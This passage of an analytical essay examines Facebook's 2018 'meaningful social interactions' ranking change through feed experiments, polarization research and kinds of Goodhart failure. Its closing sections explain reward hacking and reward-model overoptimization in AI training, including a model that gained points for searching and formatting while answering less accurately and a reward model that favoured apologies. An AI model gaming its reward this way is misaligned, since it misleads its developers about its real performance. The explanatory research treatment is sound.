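If the parties' account is right, the effect would have reached even people whose feeds Facebook didn't rank. Someone who follows a party that now uses four out of five posts to attack opponents would see those attacks in a chronological feed too.

### Two tests of an unranked feed

If ranking favours political argument, people should see less politics when Facebook turns the ranking off. Two large tests gave opposite answers.

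According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Those users hid 50% more posts than usual and saw twice as many posts from public Pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. These two results suggest that the ranked feed was closer to what people wanted, despite MSI's flaws. In what seems to be the same test, MSI fell by about 20% and views of political posts fell by about 15%.

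In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), part of the 2020 election project, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. After three months, the share of political content in what people saw on Facebook was 15% higher than in the ranked feed, and the share of political news was 40% higher. Taken at face value, these results suggest that Facebook's ranking in 2020 was reducing the share of political content people saw.

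The two figures conflict partly because the 2018 one is a number of views and the 2020 one is a share of views. People on the chronological feed in 2020 spent about 20% less time on Facebook. If the number of posts they saw fell by as much, they viewed 1.15 × 0.80 = 0.92 times the usual number of political posts, a drop of 8%. The difference in units can't be the whole explanation, because the share of politics seems to have fallen in 2018 as well.

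The ranking had also changed by 2020. Facebook had cut back downstream MSI for civic posts that spring, and in September it told staff that it would reduce the weight of an angry reaction to zero around the start of October. The academics were therefore switching off a formula that already favoured political argument less than the early 2018 one had. The tests also differed in length, and the 2018 results covered only ten days. The 2018 feed still moved posts up when they received new comments and demoted some harmful content, so it was not purely chronological.

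It is hard to say how much each of these differences matters. In any case, neither test isolates the effect of the 2018 change, because both compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, and Facebook had been ranking by predicted engagement for years before MSI. A test of the change would have to compare the new weights with the old ones. Facebook ran such tests before launch, but the results for hostile content are not public.

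Political content isn't necessarily hostile, either. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, an analysis by a former Facebook researcher, points out that ranking in 2020 reduced the political content people saw from sources on their own side, compared with the chronological feed. He concludes that the ranked feed was, if anything, less polarizing.

### From hostile posts to hostile attitudes

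People can see more hostile posts without becoming more hostile themselves. Researchers usually test whether people have become more hostile by measuring *affective polarization*, which is how much people like their own party and dislike the other. They ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees and take the difference between the two ratings.

In the 2020 Facebook trials, neither removing reshares nor using a chronological feed had a significant effect on polarization. These were large experiments on the platform itself, and they count against any claim that Facebook's ranking was quickly making Americans hate each other. They do not rule out a smaller effect. The former Facebook researcher, who calls the studies excellent, says the data are too noisy to detect small effects that could build up over time.

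Turning a ranking off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had used the chronological feed before it began. Those of them who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not shift in the opposite direction.

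Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference partly to whom people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Most participants in the 2020 Facebook trials had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so some of its influence could have survived in the friends, groups and Pages they had added. But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization in either direction.

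The 2020 project was also limited by what Meta allowed the academics to test. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project for three years as its independent rapporteur. Wagner considers the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but describes them as "independence by permission". Meta paid for the research, though the academics took no money themselves. They had no access to the raw data on individual users. They could switch existing features off, but Meta didn't let them invent new ways of ranking.

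Researchers have since got around this with browser extensions that rearrange a feed after the platform has sent it. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used an extension on X with a language model that found posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts up the feed for some users and down for others. The sample was 1,256 Americans, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Moving the posts up increased polarization and moving them down reduced it, with an effect of about 2 degrees after ten days.

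In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. The other three added or substituted content, such as news from credible sources or political posts that both parties' supporters would find interesting.

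On average across the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, and the broader index of polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, calls this a small change. Only two alternatives, one that moved outrage down and one that added news, had a statistically significant effect by themselves.

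In the United States, the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so 1.5 degrees is about two and a half years of growth. The experiment may understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people still saw the normal feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its own ranking, partly because this would change the incentives of people who write posts. By the same reasoning, MSI's effect on polarization, if it had one, was probably larger than a short experiment on individual users would detect.

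None of these experiments tested MSI, but together they make it plausible that ranking hostile posts higher makes people somewhat more hostile towards the other party. How much MSI contributed depends on how many more hostile posts it put in people's feeds, and none of the published documents gives that number.

### Facebook's reply

When the Wall Street Journal published its report in 2021, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said research showed that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

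This is true, and it is a good answer to the claim that Facebook created partisan hostility. A comparison between countries also counts against that claim. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* notes that affective polarization has declined in Britain, Japan and Germany, where people also use social media. That decline would be hard to explain if feed ranking were the main cause of polarization.

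But Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the new ranking rewarded outrage in news and politics and that publishers and parties were adapting to it. Both could be true in a country that was already divided. We can't tell from the age of the trend whether a Polish party changed its posts in 2018, or whether downstream MSI helped false stories spread.

Meta made a similar argument about the 2020 trials. Nick Clegg, one of its executives, said they added to the research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner told Hendrix that some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers show, and the former Facebook researcher says the company is wrong to think the results clear it of blame. Few serious critics think social media is the only cause, so evidence against that idea does little to rebut them.

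Facebook conceded more through its actions than in its statement. In August 2021, it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of feed ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. The data scientists had made a similar point in their memos.

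Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* includes a fuller version of the company's statement, which also defends the original purpose by citing research showing that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's wellbeing "than the alternative". That finding may hold for messages from close friends, but it doesn't apply to 16,000 comments under a BuzzFeed post.

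### Did anyone feel worse?

No published study appears to have measured how MSI affected users' wellbeing. The closest may be an internal survey on a 2018 ranking experiment, which Cameron and colleagues list among the published documents. They describe it as a study of users' overall response after Facebook adjusted the metric in mid-2018, and they don't mention wellbeing.

Research on Twitter suggests that political feeds can affect people's mood. Stray and colleagues cite a study by Milli and colleagues in which users felt angry or sad when they viewed political tweets that the platform recommended. In another study they cite, researchers repeatedly asked people how they felt, and Twitter use was associated with a short-term drop in wellbeing. Stray and colleagues treat both studies as suggestive because the studies are observational.

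The experiments have found no lasting effect on wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues saw no significant change when people moved between X's two feeds. Stray and colleagues saw none after months of ranking intended to be healthier, and those who got this ranking reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms than the control group. So changing a feed can make people a little less hostile towards their political opponents without making them happier or the feed more pleasant to use.

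These results come from feeds full of news and politics, and from changes quite unlike MSI. Facebook's formula gave more weight both to close friends and to arguments among strangers, and the amount of each would have varied between users. Someone whose feed was mostly posts from her sisters and old classmates may have gained a little, while someone in several angry local politics groups may have lost. If so, the average effect on wellbeing could have been close to zero even though the change affected both of them.

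## Which kinds of Goodhart failure the case shows

If ranking by MSI brought people more arguments, the problem falls under Goodhart's law, which covers several failures that work in different ways and need different repairs. Facebook could improve a noisy count by choosing better weights, but that would help less with publishers who rewrite their posts to suit the formula, because they can adapt to the new weights too.

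### From the money supply to a general rule

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most badly for the measures that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still states the law in those words.

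*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own account, calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The post adds that the law contains the core of the Lucas critique, a more developed argument in economics. When a government changes how it controls people, they change their behaviour, so a relationship observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

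Most people know the law in the shorter form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader because it applies to any measure, whether or not anyone has first observed a statistical relationship. But both versions assume that the measure or regularity was reliable before people put pressure on it. For MSI, the nearest thing to an observed regularity was Kraut and Burke's finding that comments from close friends were associated with small gains in wellbeing, and nobody had reported a similar relationship for the MSI count as a whole.

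*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's simplest model, a regulator wants a high value of a goal G but can only see a metric M, so it sets a threshold and allows only the states in which M is above it. Facebook would be the regulator, the states would be the posts waiting for Juan, and the threshold would be the score a post needs to appear in his feed. The paper distinguishes four ways the relationship between goal and metric can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

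### A noisy count

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the target plus some random error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

To see how this kind of failure would affect a feed, suppose that each post has a net benefit to the people who see it and a level of hostility. Suppose also that the count, net benefit and hostility are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relationships between them are linear), and that the count has invented correlations of 0.3 with net benefit and 0.4 with hostility. A post whose count is x standard deviations above the mean is then, on average, 0.3x standard deviations above the mean on net benefit and 0.4x above it on hostility.

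If the feed shows the top 1% of posts by count, and counts follow a bell curve, those posts average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean count. They therefore average 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 above the mean on benefit and 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 above it on hostility.

| Posts shown | Average count | Average benefit | Average hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
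| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.01 | 1.35 |

The ranked feed is much more hostile than a random selection of posts, but it is also better for people. Stricter selection increases both hostility and benefit. Ranking on benefit directly would have worked much better, giving the top 1% of posts an average benefit of 2.67, but Facebook could not observe benefit. Under these assumptions, a proxy with any positive correlation still improves its target on average. If ranking by MSI left people worse off, noise alone can't explain it.

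This depends on "benefit" already being net of the harm from hostility. If it left out that harm, and one standard deviation of hostility cancelled one standard deviation of benefit, the top 1% would come out at 0.80 − 1.07 = −0.27. But then the count would have been a badly chosen proxy, negatively correlated with users' overall good before Facebook ranked anything by it, and optimization would not have changed that relationship.

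*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat because you can "just use Bayes", which here means discounting each score for the error it is likely to contain. If a post's count is 3 standard deviations above the mean, Facebook should expect its benefit to be only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. This makes the forecast more accurate, but discounting every post by the same factor leaves them in the same order, so Juan would see the same feed. To improve the order, Facebook needed more information about each interaction, and the relationship multipliers supplied some.

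Whether noise belongs under Goodhart's law is debatable. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the original law doesn't seem to be about the regressional kind, and that a definition that includes it is very broad. In the example, the correlation between count and benefit across all available posts is still 0.3 after the ranking, so the regularity still holds. But among the top 1%, the correlation is only about 0.10, because those posts have similarly high counts. Someone who looked only at posts that reached the feed would think the relationship had nearly disappeared.

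The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption, because it makes very large errors rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often that gap is very large. Long tails make Goodhart failures more likely. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

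Facebook's totals look long-tailed. The BuzzFeed post about white people would have earned up to 144,000 points for its comments, about 750 times the score of the invented family photo, and it is hard to believe it did 750 times as much good. A team that has to raise total MSI has reason to want more posts like that. Juan's own feed has some protection because the system forecasts his actions, and one significant comment from him can add at most 30 points, even if he is certain to write it. Downstream MSI has no such limit because it forecasts comments from everyone further along the chain.

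### Political posts and very high scores

The correlation between a post's score and its benefit to the reader can be positive for posts as a whole and negative for public political ones. Suppose a high-scoring personal post leaves a reader 1 point better off on some scale, and a high-scoring political post leaves her 1 point worse off. If her feed shows seven personal posts and three political ones, the average is (7 − 3)/10 = +0.4. Someone in several local politics groups might see two personal posts and eight political ones, for an average of (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. If most users have feeds like the first reader's, the metric will look like a reasonable proxy in any company-wide average.

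This explanation fits the internal evidence well. One memo found that users considered content from close connections more meaningful, while the data scientists who raised concerns were worried specifically about politics and news. But the explanation doesn't require optimization to have changed political posts. In 2016, a thread about immigration could already have drawn hundreds of comments without doing anyone any good. The ranking makes this matter more by moving such threads up the feed.

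Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where selecting for a metric pushes things into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. They describe two versions. In the first, the formula relating the metric to the goal is a simplification that works well enough over the observed range but badly outside it. In the second, a different process takes over beyond some point. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

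MSI was vulnerable to the first version because it added up comments as if each were worth the same. Suppose, using an invented formula, that the true benefit of n comments on a post is n − n²/200. Ten comments are then worth 9.5, so a simple count is nearly right. The benefit peaks at 50 with a hundred comments, falls to zero at two hundred, and reaches −150 at three hundred. A system that only counts comments would still rank the post with three hundred above the post with a hundred.

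Facebook's evidence came from the low end of any such curve. Kraut and Burke's estimates were for about 50 or 60 extra comments from close friends, and the experiments behind the weights gave posts slightly more likes or comments. Neither could show what happens at 16,000 comments. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional failure to interpolation, and says that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the behaviour can change sharply.

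The second version is also plausible. Twenty comments under a post are often a conversation among people who know the author, while eighty are more likely to include strangers drawn by the post's popularity and a few accounts that comment on everything. At that size, the count may mostly reflect how those strangers and frequent commenters behave. But no published document plots benefit against score, so we don't know whether the relationship changes as scores rise, or at what point.

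### Comments without closeness

Noise and extreme scores can cause trouble even if Facebook only chooses among things that already exist, but causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as the case where the path from proxy to goal is indirect and the regulator's action changes how the two are related. When Facebook ranks Juan's feed, it selects among posts his friends have already written, but it also intervenes on comments, because nobody can comment on a post until they see it.

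Suppose closeness between two people makes them comment on each other's posts and also makes them happier. Comments will then correlate with happiness, even if commenting doesn't make anyone happier. Now suppose the feed shows a woman's holiday photo to a classmate she has half forgotten, when he is likely to write "That looks like a great trip!" If he does, his comment adds as much to the metric as any friend's comment would, but the two may be no closer and she may be no happier.

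Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation, because it sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. They also describe interventions on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, and on an intermediate step between them. Here the shared cause is closeness to friends. If Facebook had increased it, comments and happiness would both have risen, but the company could then have inferred less about differences in happiness from differences in comments. For the intermediate step, suppose happy people open the app more often and therefore comment more. Sending everyone notifications would then produce comments without the happiness that used to precede them.

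*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a system can learn to write longer answers that are no better.

How well causal Goodhart fits MSI depends on whether comments cause any of the benefit. Kraut and Burke's surveys suggest they do, but the researchers did not assign comments at random. A classmate's comment could also revive a friendship. If comments had no effect on wellbeing, increasing them would be useless but not harmful. Explaining why people felt worse would require another cause, such as arguments in comments taking up an evening they would otherwise have spent with friends.

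The formula's multiplier for friends is a better causal example. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator's actions can spoil a measure even if the regulator understood it perfectly. For example, someone might use a good model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills will change the wind. A Facebook employee argued that ranking had changed what it means to add a friend. If so, ranking spoiled the multiplier in the same way. The published papers include no measurement that would settle whether the employee was right.

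### Publishers who adapt

In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's makes the proxy stop tracking what the regulator wants. This doesn't require malice, since a political party pursuing votes can undermine Facebook's metric without particularly wanting to.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a metric for purposes they already had from agents whom the regulator has given a reason to raise it. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a story (perhaps untrue) that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment. Facebook's reward for raising the metric was reach. In their notation, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric, so a party that wanted votes now wants votes and comments. It could choose the angriest of the posts it was going to write anyway, or write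 attacks it would not otherwise have written. The European parties' complaints to Facebook's researchers, if accurate, describe some of these additional attacks.

Two lines of research in machine learning make this precise. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to choose students, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. The paper models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at some loss to himself. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will change them only if the change gets him accepted and the loss is less than 2. Jury wants decisions that are correct for Contestant's original features, and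 has to choose a rule with his response in mind.

Sometimes Jury can do this perfectly. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people deserve acceptance if they have a score of at least 50, and Jury gets every decision right by moving the cut-off to 52. But people who were already qualified at 50 then have to make an extra effort.

Hennessy and Goodhart apply the same idea to a numerical score, which is closer to MSI. A statistician learns weights from past data that nobody has manipulated and publishes them, and people then inflate their inputs. If the cost of inflating an input rises with the square of the amount, people inflate each input in proportion to its weight, so the resulting error in the score grows with the square of the weight. MSI launched with weights of 1 for a like and 30 for a significant comment. If both cost the same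 to inflate, publishers would inflate comments 30 times as much as likes, which would add 30 × 30 = 900 times as many points. In practice, a comment is harder to obtain than a like, but the model still gives a clear reason to expect publishers to provoke comments rather than plead for likes.

In the simplest version of their model, everyone inflates their score by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract a constant. A ranking wouldn't need the correction, because adding the same number to every post's score leaves the order unchanged. But publishers differ in what they are willing to post. If BuzzFeed refuses to post something that a competitor will post, the competitor moves up in the ranking.

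Strategic classification leaves out part of the harm in the MSI case. When parents buy books that go unread, the student doesn't change, and Jury, the player that classifies her, still aims to judge her as she was before the purchase. But when a party replaces a post about pensions with an attack on its opponents, it changes what its followers read. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) provides a framework that can include this change. In that framework, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which can itself make default more likely.

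In performative prediction, examples come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the model in use, rather than from a fixed distribution as in ordinary machine learning. Both people's features and their outcomes can change with the model, so strategic classification is a special case, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, which may lead to performative stability. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) defines this as an equilibrium in which the model is the best one for the data that its own use has produced.

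If, to use invented rates, 4% of viewers comment on a party's attack posts and 1% on its positive posts, and the party posts equal numbers of each, a simple model whose only input is the post's author will learn to predict a comment rate of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5%. Facebook ranks posts by predicted comments, and the party responds by making 80% of its posts attacks, which is the change one Polish team reported. The true rate is now 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4%, so the model's predictions are too low. After Facebook retrains it, the model predicts 3.4%. If the party keeps this mix, perhaps because its supporters would object to more attacks, the prediction stays accurate.

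The system is now stable, and its forecasts are right on average. The Page's posts earn more comments than before, and its followers see eight attacks in every ten posts instead of five. Engineers who monitored only forecast accuracy would have noticed a temporary error and fixed it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that a broad class of learning algorithms will reach such a stable point however the population responds to the model. Stability in this sense describes how well the model predicts, not whether readers are better off.

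### Was there a good measure to spoil?

One might object that this wasn't a Goodhart failure, because MSI was a poor proxy from the start. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses and Strathern a measure that stops being good, which both imply that the measure worked at first. But the invented thread of condolences, the quarrel over the house and the pile-on would each have scored 750 on the day Facebook introduced the formula, before anyone had adapted to it. Similarly, a thermometer that shows 20 degrees in every room will produce bad results if it is connected to the heating, but it was already faulty before it was connected.

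A simulation in Carvalho's *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) shows how this can happen. Simulated users in a network play a game with their neighbours in which each can cooperate or cheat. A user who is unhappy with a cheating neighbour looks for a replacement, and the recommender suggests one. Carvalho counts these replacements as engagement. Among the simple recommenders he compared, engagement was highest with the one that always suggested cheaters and lowest with the one that always suggested cooperators. The measure rises when users are dissatisfied, so it was a bad proxy for their welfare before any system maximized it. Systems trained to maximize engagement generally led to worse outcomes, but not always.

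The objection is right about part of MSI. A proxy is *invalid* if it has little or no relationship with its target, or a negative one, before anyone optimizes it, and *degraded* if optimization has weakened a relationship that was once useful. A company can catch an invalid proxy by checking it before launch, but a proxy that degrades later would pass the same check.

To tell an invalid proxy from a degraded one, Facebook could have taken a random sample of posts from 2017, scored them with the launch weights, and asked people who saw them whether they were better off for it, then done the same with posts from 2019. If the scores were only weakly related to people's answers in both years, the proxy was invalid. If the relationship was good in 2017 but weaker in 2019, the proxy had degraded, provided nothing else had changed. The samples would have to include posts that the ranking had kept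 out of people's feeds, so Facebook would have had to show some of those posts to people for the study. Otherwise selection alone could produce a drop like the one from 0.30 to 0.10 in the normal example, and the company would mistake it for a change in the posts.

More detailed results would help to identify the mechanism.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High-scoring political posts from 2017 already did readers no good | Invalid for political posts from the start |
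| In both years, benefit rises with the score and then falls among the highest scores | Extremal |
| Showing posts to randomly chosen friends brings more comments but no more closeness | Causal |
| The relationship weakens after launch for publishers' posts, but not for those of private users | Adversarial |

None of these results is public. There is no memo from before the change to compare with the November 2018 memo on outrage, and the parties' comparisons of before and after are based on memory rather than measurements.

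On this evidence, the count was probably invalid from the start for strangers' comments on political posts, since nobody had shown that such comments do people any good. If the parties' accounts are accurate, it then became a worse measure as they learned what the ranking rewarded. But comments from close friends had a modest link with wellbeing in 2017, and nothing in the published documents suggests that they lost it. A survey about a few thousand existing posts could have revealed the problem with strangers' comments before January 2018, but not what a Polish party would be posting a year later.

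## How closely it matches reward failures in AI training

Developers of AI systems also choose a score and train a system to raise it. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each result a numerical score, and training adjusts the system's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise that score. Nobody has a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during training, so people don't have to read them all.

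*Reward misspecification* means training a system on a reward that differs from what its designers want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores higher on the specified reward while doing worse on the intended one. A reward model can pick up a flaw from its training examples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a chatbot could raise its score by apologising.

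Zuckerberg told investors that a panel's survey answers were the "ground truth" for the feed, and a system built that way would have had something like a reward model. The leaked formula was cruder. It listed actions and gave each one points that staff had fixed in advance. AI developers also write rewards like this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. Its training reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the right one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum output length didn't help, because the model could still earn those points without answering correctly. MSI had the same weakness, since a comment earned points whether or not it left anyone better off.

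### When it is safe to raise a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If J is the expected reward under a policy, this means that there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

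"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more points than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less (1 versus 2). If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe, because no set of clean rooms earns more points than another while being worth less.

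The point system stops being safe once the robot can vary what it does from day to day. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen every day earns 1 point a day and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic every day, and the bedroom as well on one day in ten, earns more points, an average of 1.1 a day, but is worth only 1.1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If a system can choose from all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The argument is simplest for policies that can flip a weighted coin at the start and stick with the result. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. Choosing between them with a weighted coin can produce any level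 of reward in between, depending on the weight. Now suppose some other policy does as well as a 60% chance of the best policy on the true reward, and as well as a 70% chance on the proxy. A 65% chance of the best policy then scores higher than that policy on the true reward but lower on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid this, every policy has to match the same coin on both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

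If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But its existence is no reason to expect a company's chosen metric to be such a proxy.

A rule for ranking Juan's feed is a policy in this sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each personal post he sees adds an average of 2 points to MSI and raises his wellbeing by 1 point, while each political post adds 3 points to MSI and lowers his wellbeing by 1 point.

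| Ranking | Personal posts | Political posts | MSI | Effect on Juan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 23 | +4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 26 | −2 |

Switching from A to B raises the metric and makes Juan worse off, so these numbers would make MSI hackable. But by the theorem, almost any other formula would be hackable too, because Facebook can mix rankings in any proportion across users and days. Counting only messages between close friends would have fit the evidence on wellbeing much better, but it would still have been hackable.

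Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves excellent behaviour that earns few points and that training would never have found. They add that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, and that in practice developers had usually been able to avoid the problem with some care. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who designed proxy rewards for a range of simulated tasks and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Because Pan's team chose the proxies themselves, that proportion does not estimate how often commercial training goes wrong.

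*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply to a real product. It compares the optimized system with a reference policy, such as a chatbot before RLHF. Reward hacking has occurred if the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing the proxy made the true reward lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the second condition as J_true(optimized) < J_true(reference).

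The natural reference policy for MSI is the feed of late 2017. Facebook's ranking hacked its metric in this sense if the count correlated with wellbeing in that feed and users ended up worse off than if Facebook had left the feed alone. Nobody has published evidence on either condition. The first may fail for strangers' comments on political posts, where the count was probably invalid from the start. So there is good evidence that MSI was misspecified as a measure of wellbeing, but much less evidence that it was hacked.

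### Choosing the best of many answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied *overoptimization*, in which a proxy works at first but fails as optimization goes further. Having people judge all the answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against the smaller models and tracked the large model's scores.

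One way to optimize is *best-of-n*. The chatbot writes n answers to a question, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this moves the chatbot from where it started, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is zero for a single answer and grows slowly after that. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely followed

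R = d(a − bd).

Here a is the rate at which optimization improves results at first, and b determines how soon optimizing the proxy stops improving them. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they extended the test to 60,000.

If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10 it is 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the chatbot's answers are no better than before any optimization, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

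| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

No real system could reach the peak in this example, but the peak is at d = a/(2b), so it comes sooner when b is larger. With b = 0.2, it falls at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. In the experiments, smaller reward models had a larger b, so weaker proxies failed sooner. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

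Ranking a feed is a lot like best-of-n, since Facebook's system picks from posts that already exist. Picking the single best of 1,000 gives a d of about 2.4. That would be short of the peak with one of these invented values of b and almost at the peak with the other. Nobody has measured a or b for MSI, so we can't tell where Facebook's ranking would fall on such a curve.

When publishers rewrite their posts to suit the formula, the pool of candidate posts changes. This is closer to reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot learns to write different answers. The true reward there also rose and then fell, following d(a − b log d). Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from its starting point for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against comparing values of d between the two methods.

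They also argue that well-behaved random error in the proxy can't explain the decline, because selecting on a noisy score still improves the target, as it did for the invented posts with bell curves. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from.

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues studied the gap between a reward model's scores and the judgements it had learned to predict. They point out that RLHF has a second gap, between those judgements and what people really want, which their set-up leaves out. In Facebook's feed, the first gap is the error in predicting whether Juan will comment, and the second is the gap between comments and Juan's wellbeing. Facebook could narrow the first by retraining its models on what Juan did yesterday, but most complaints about MSI concern the second.

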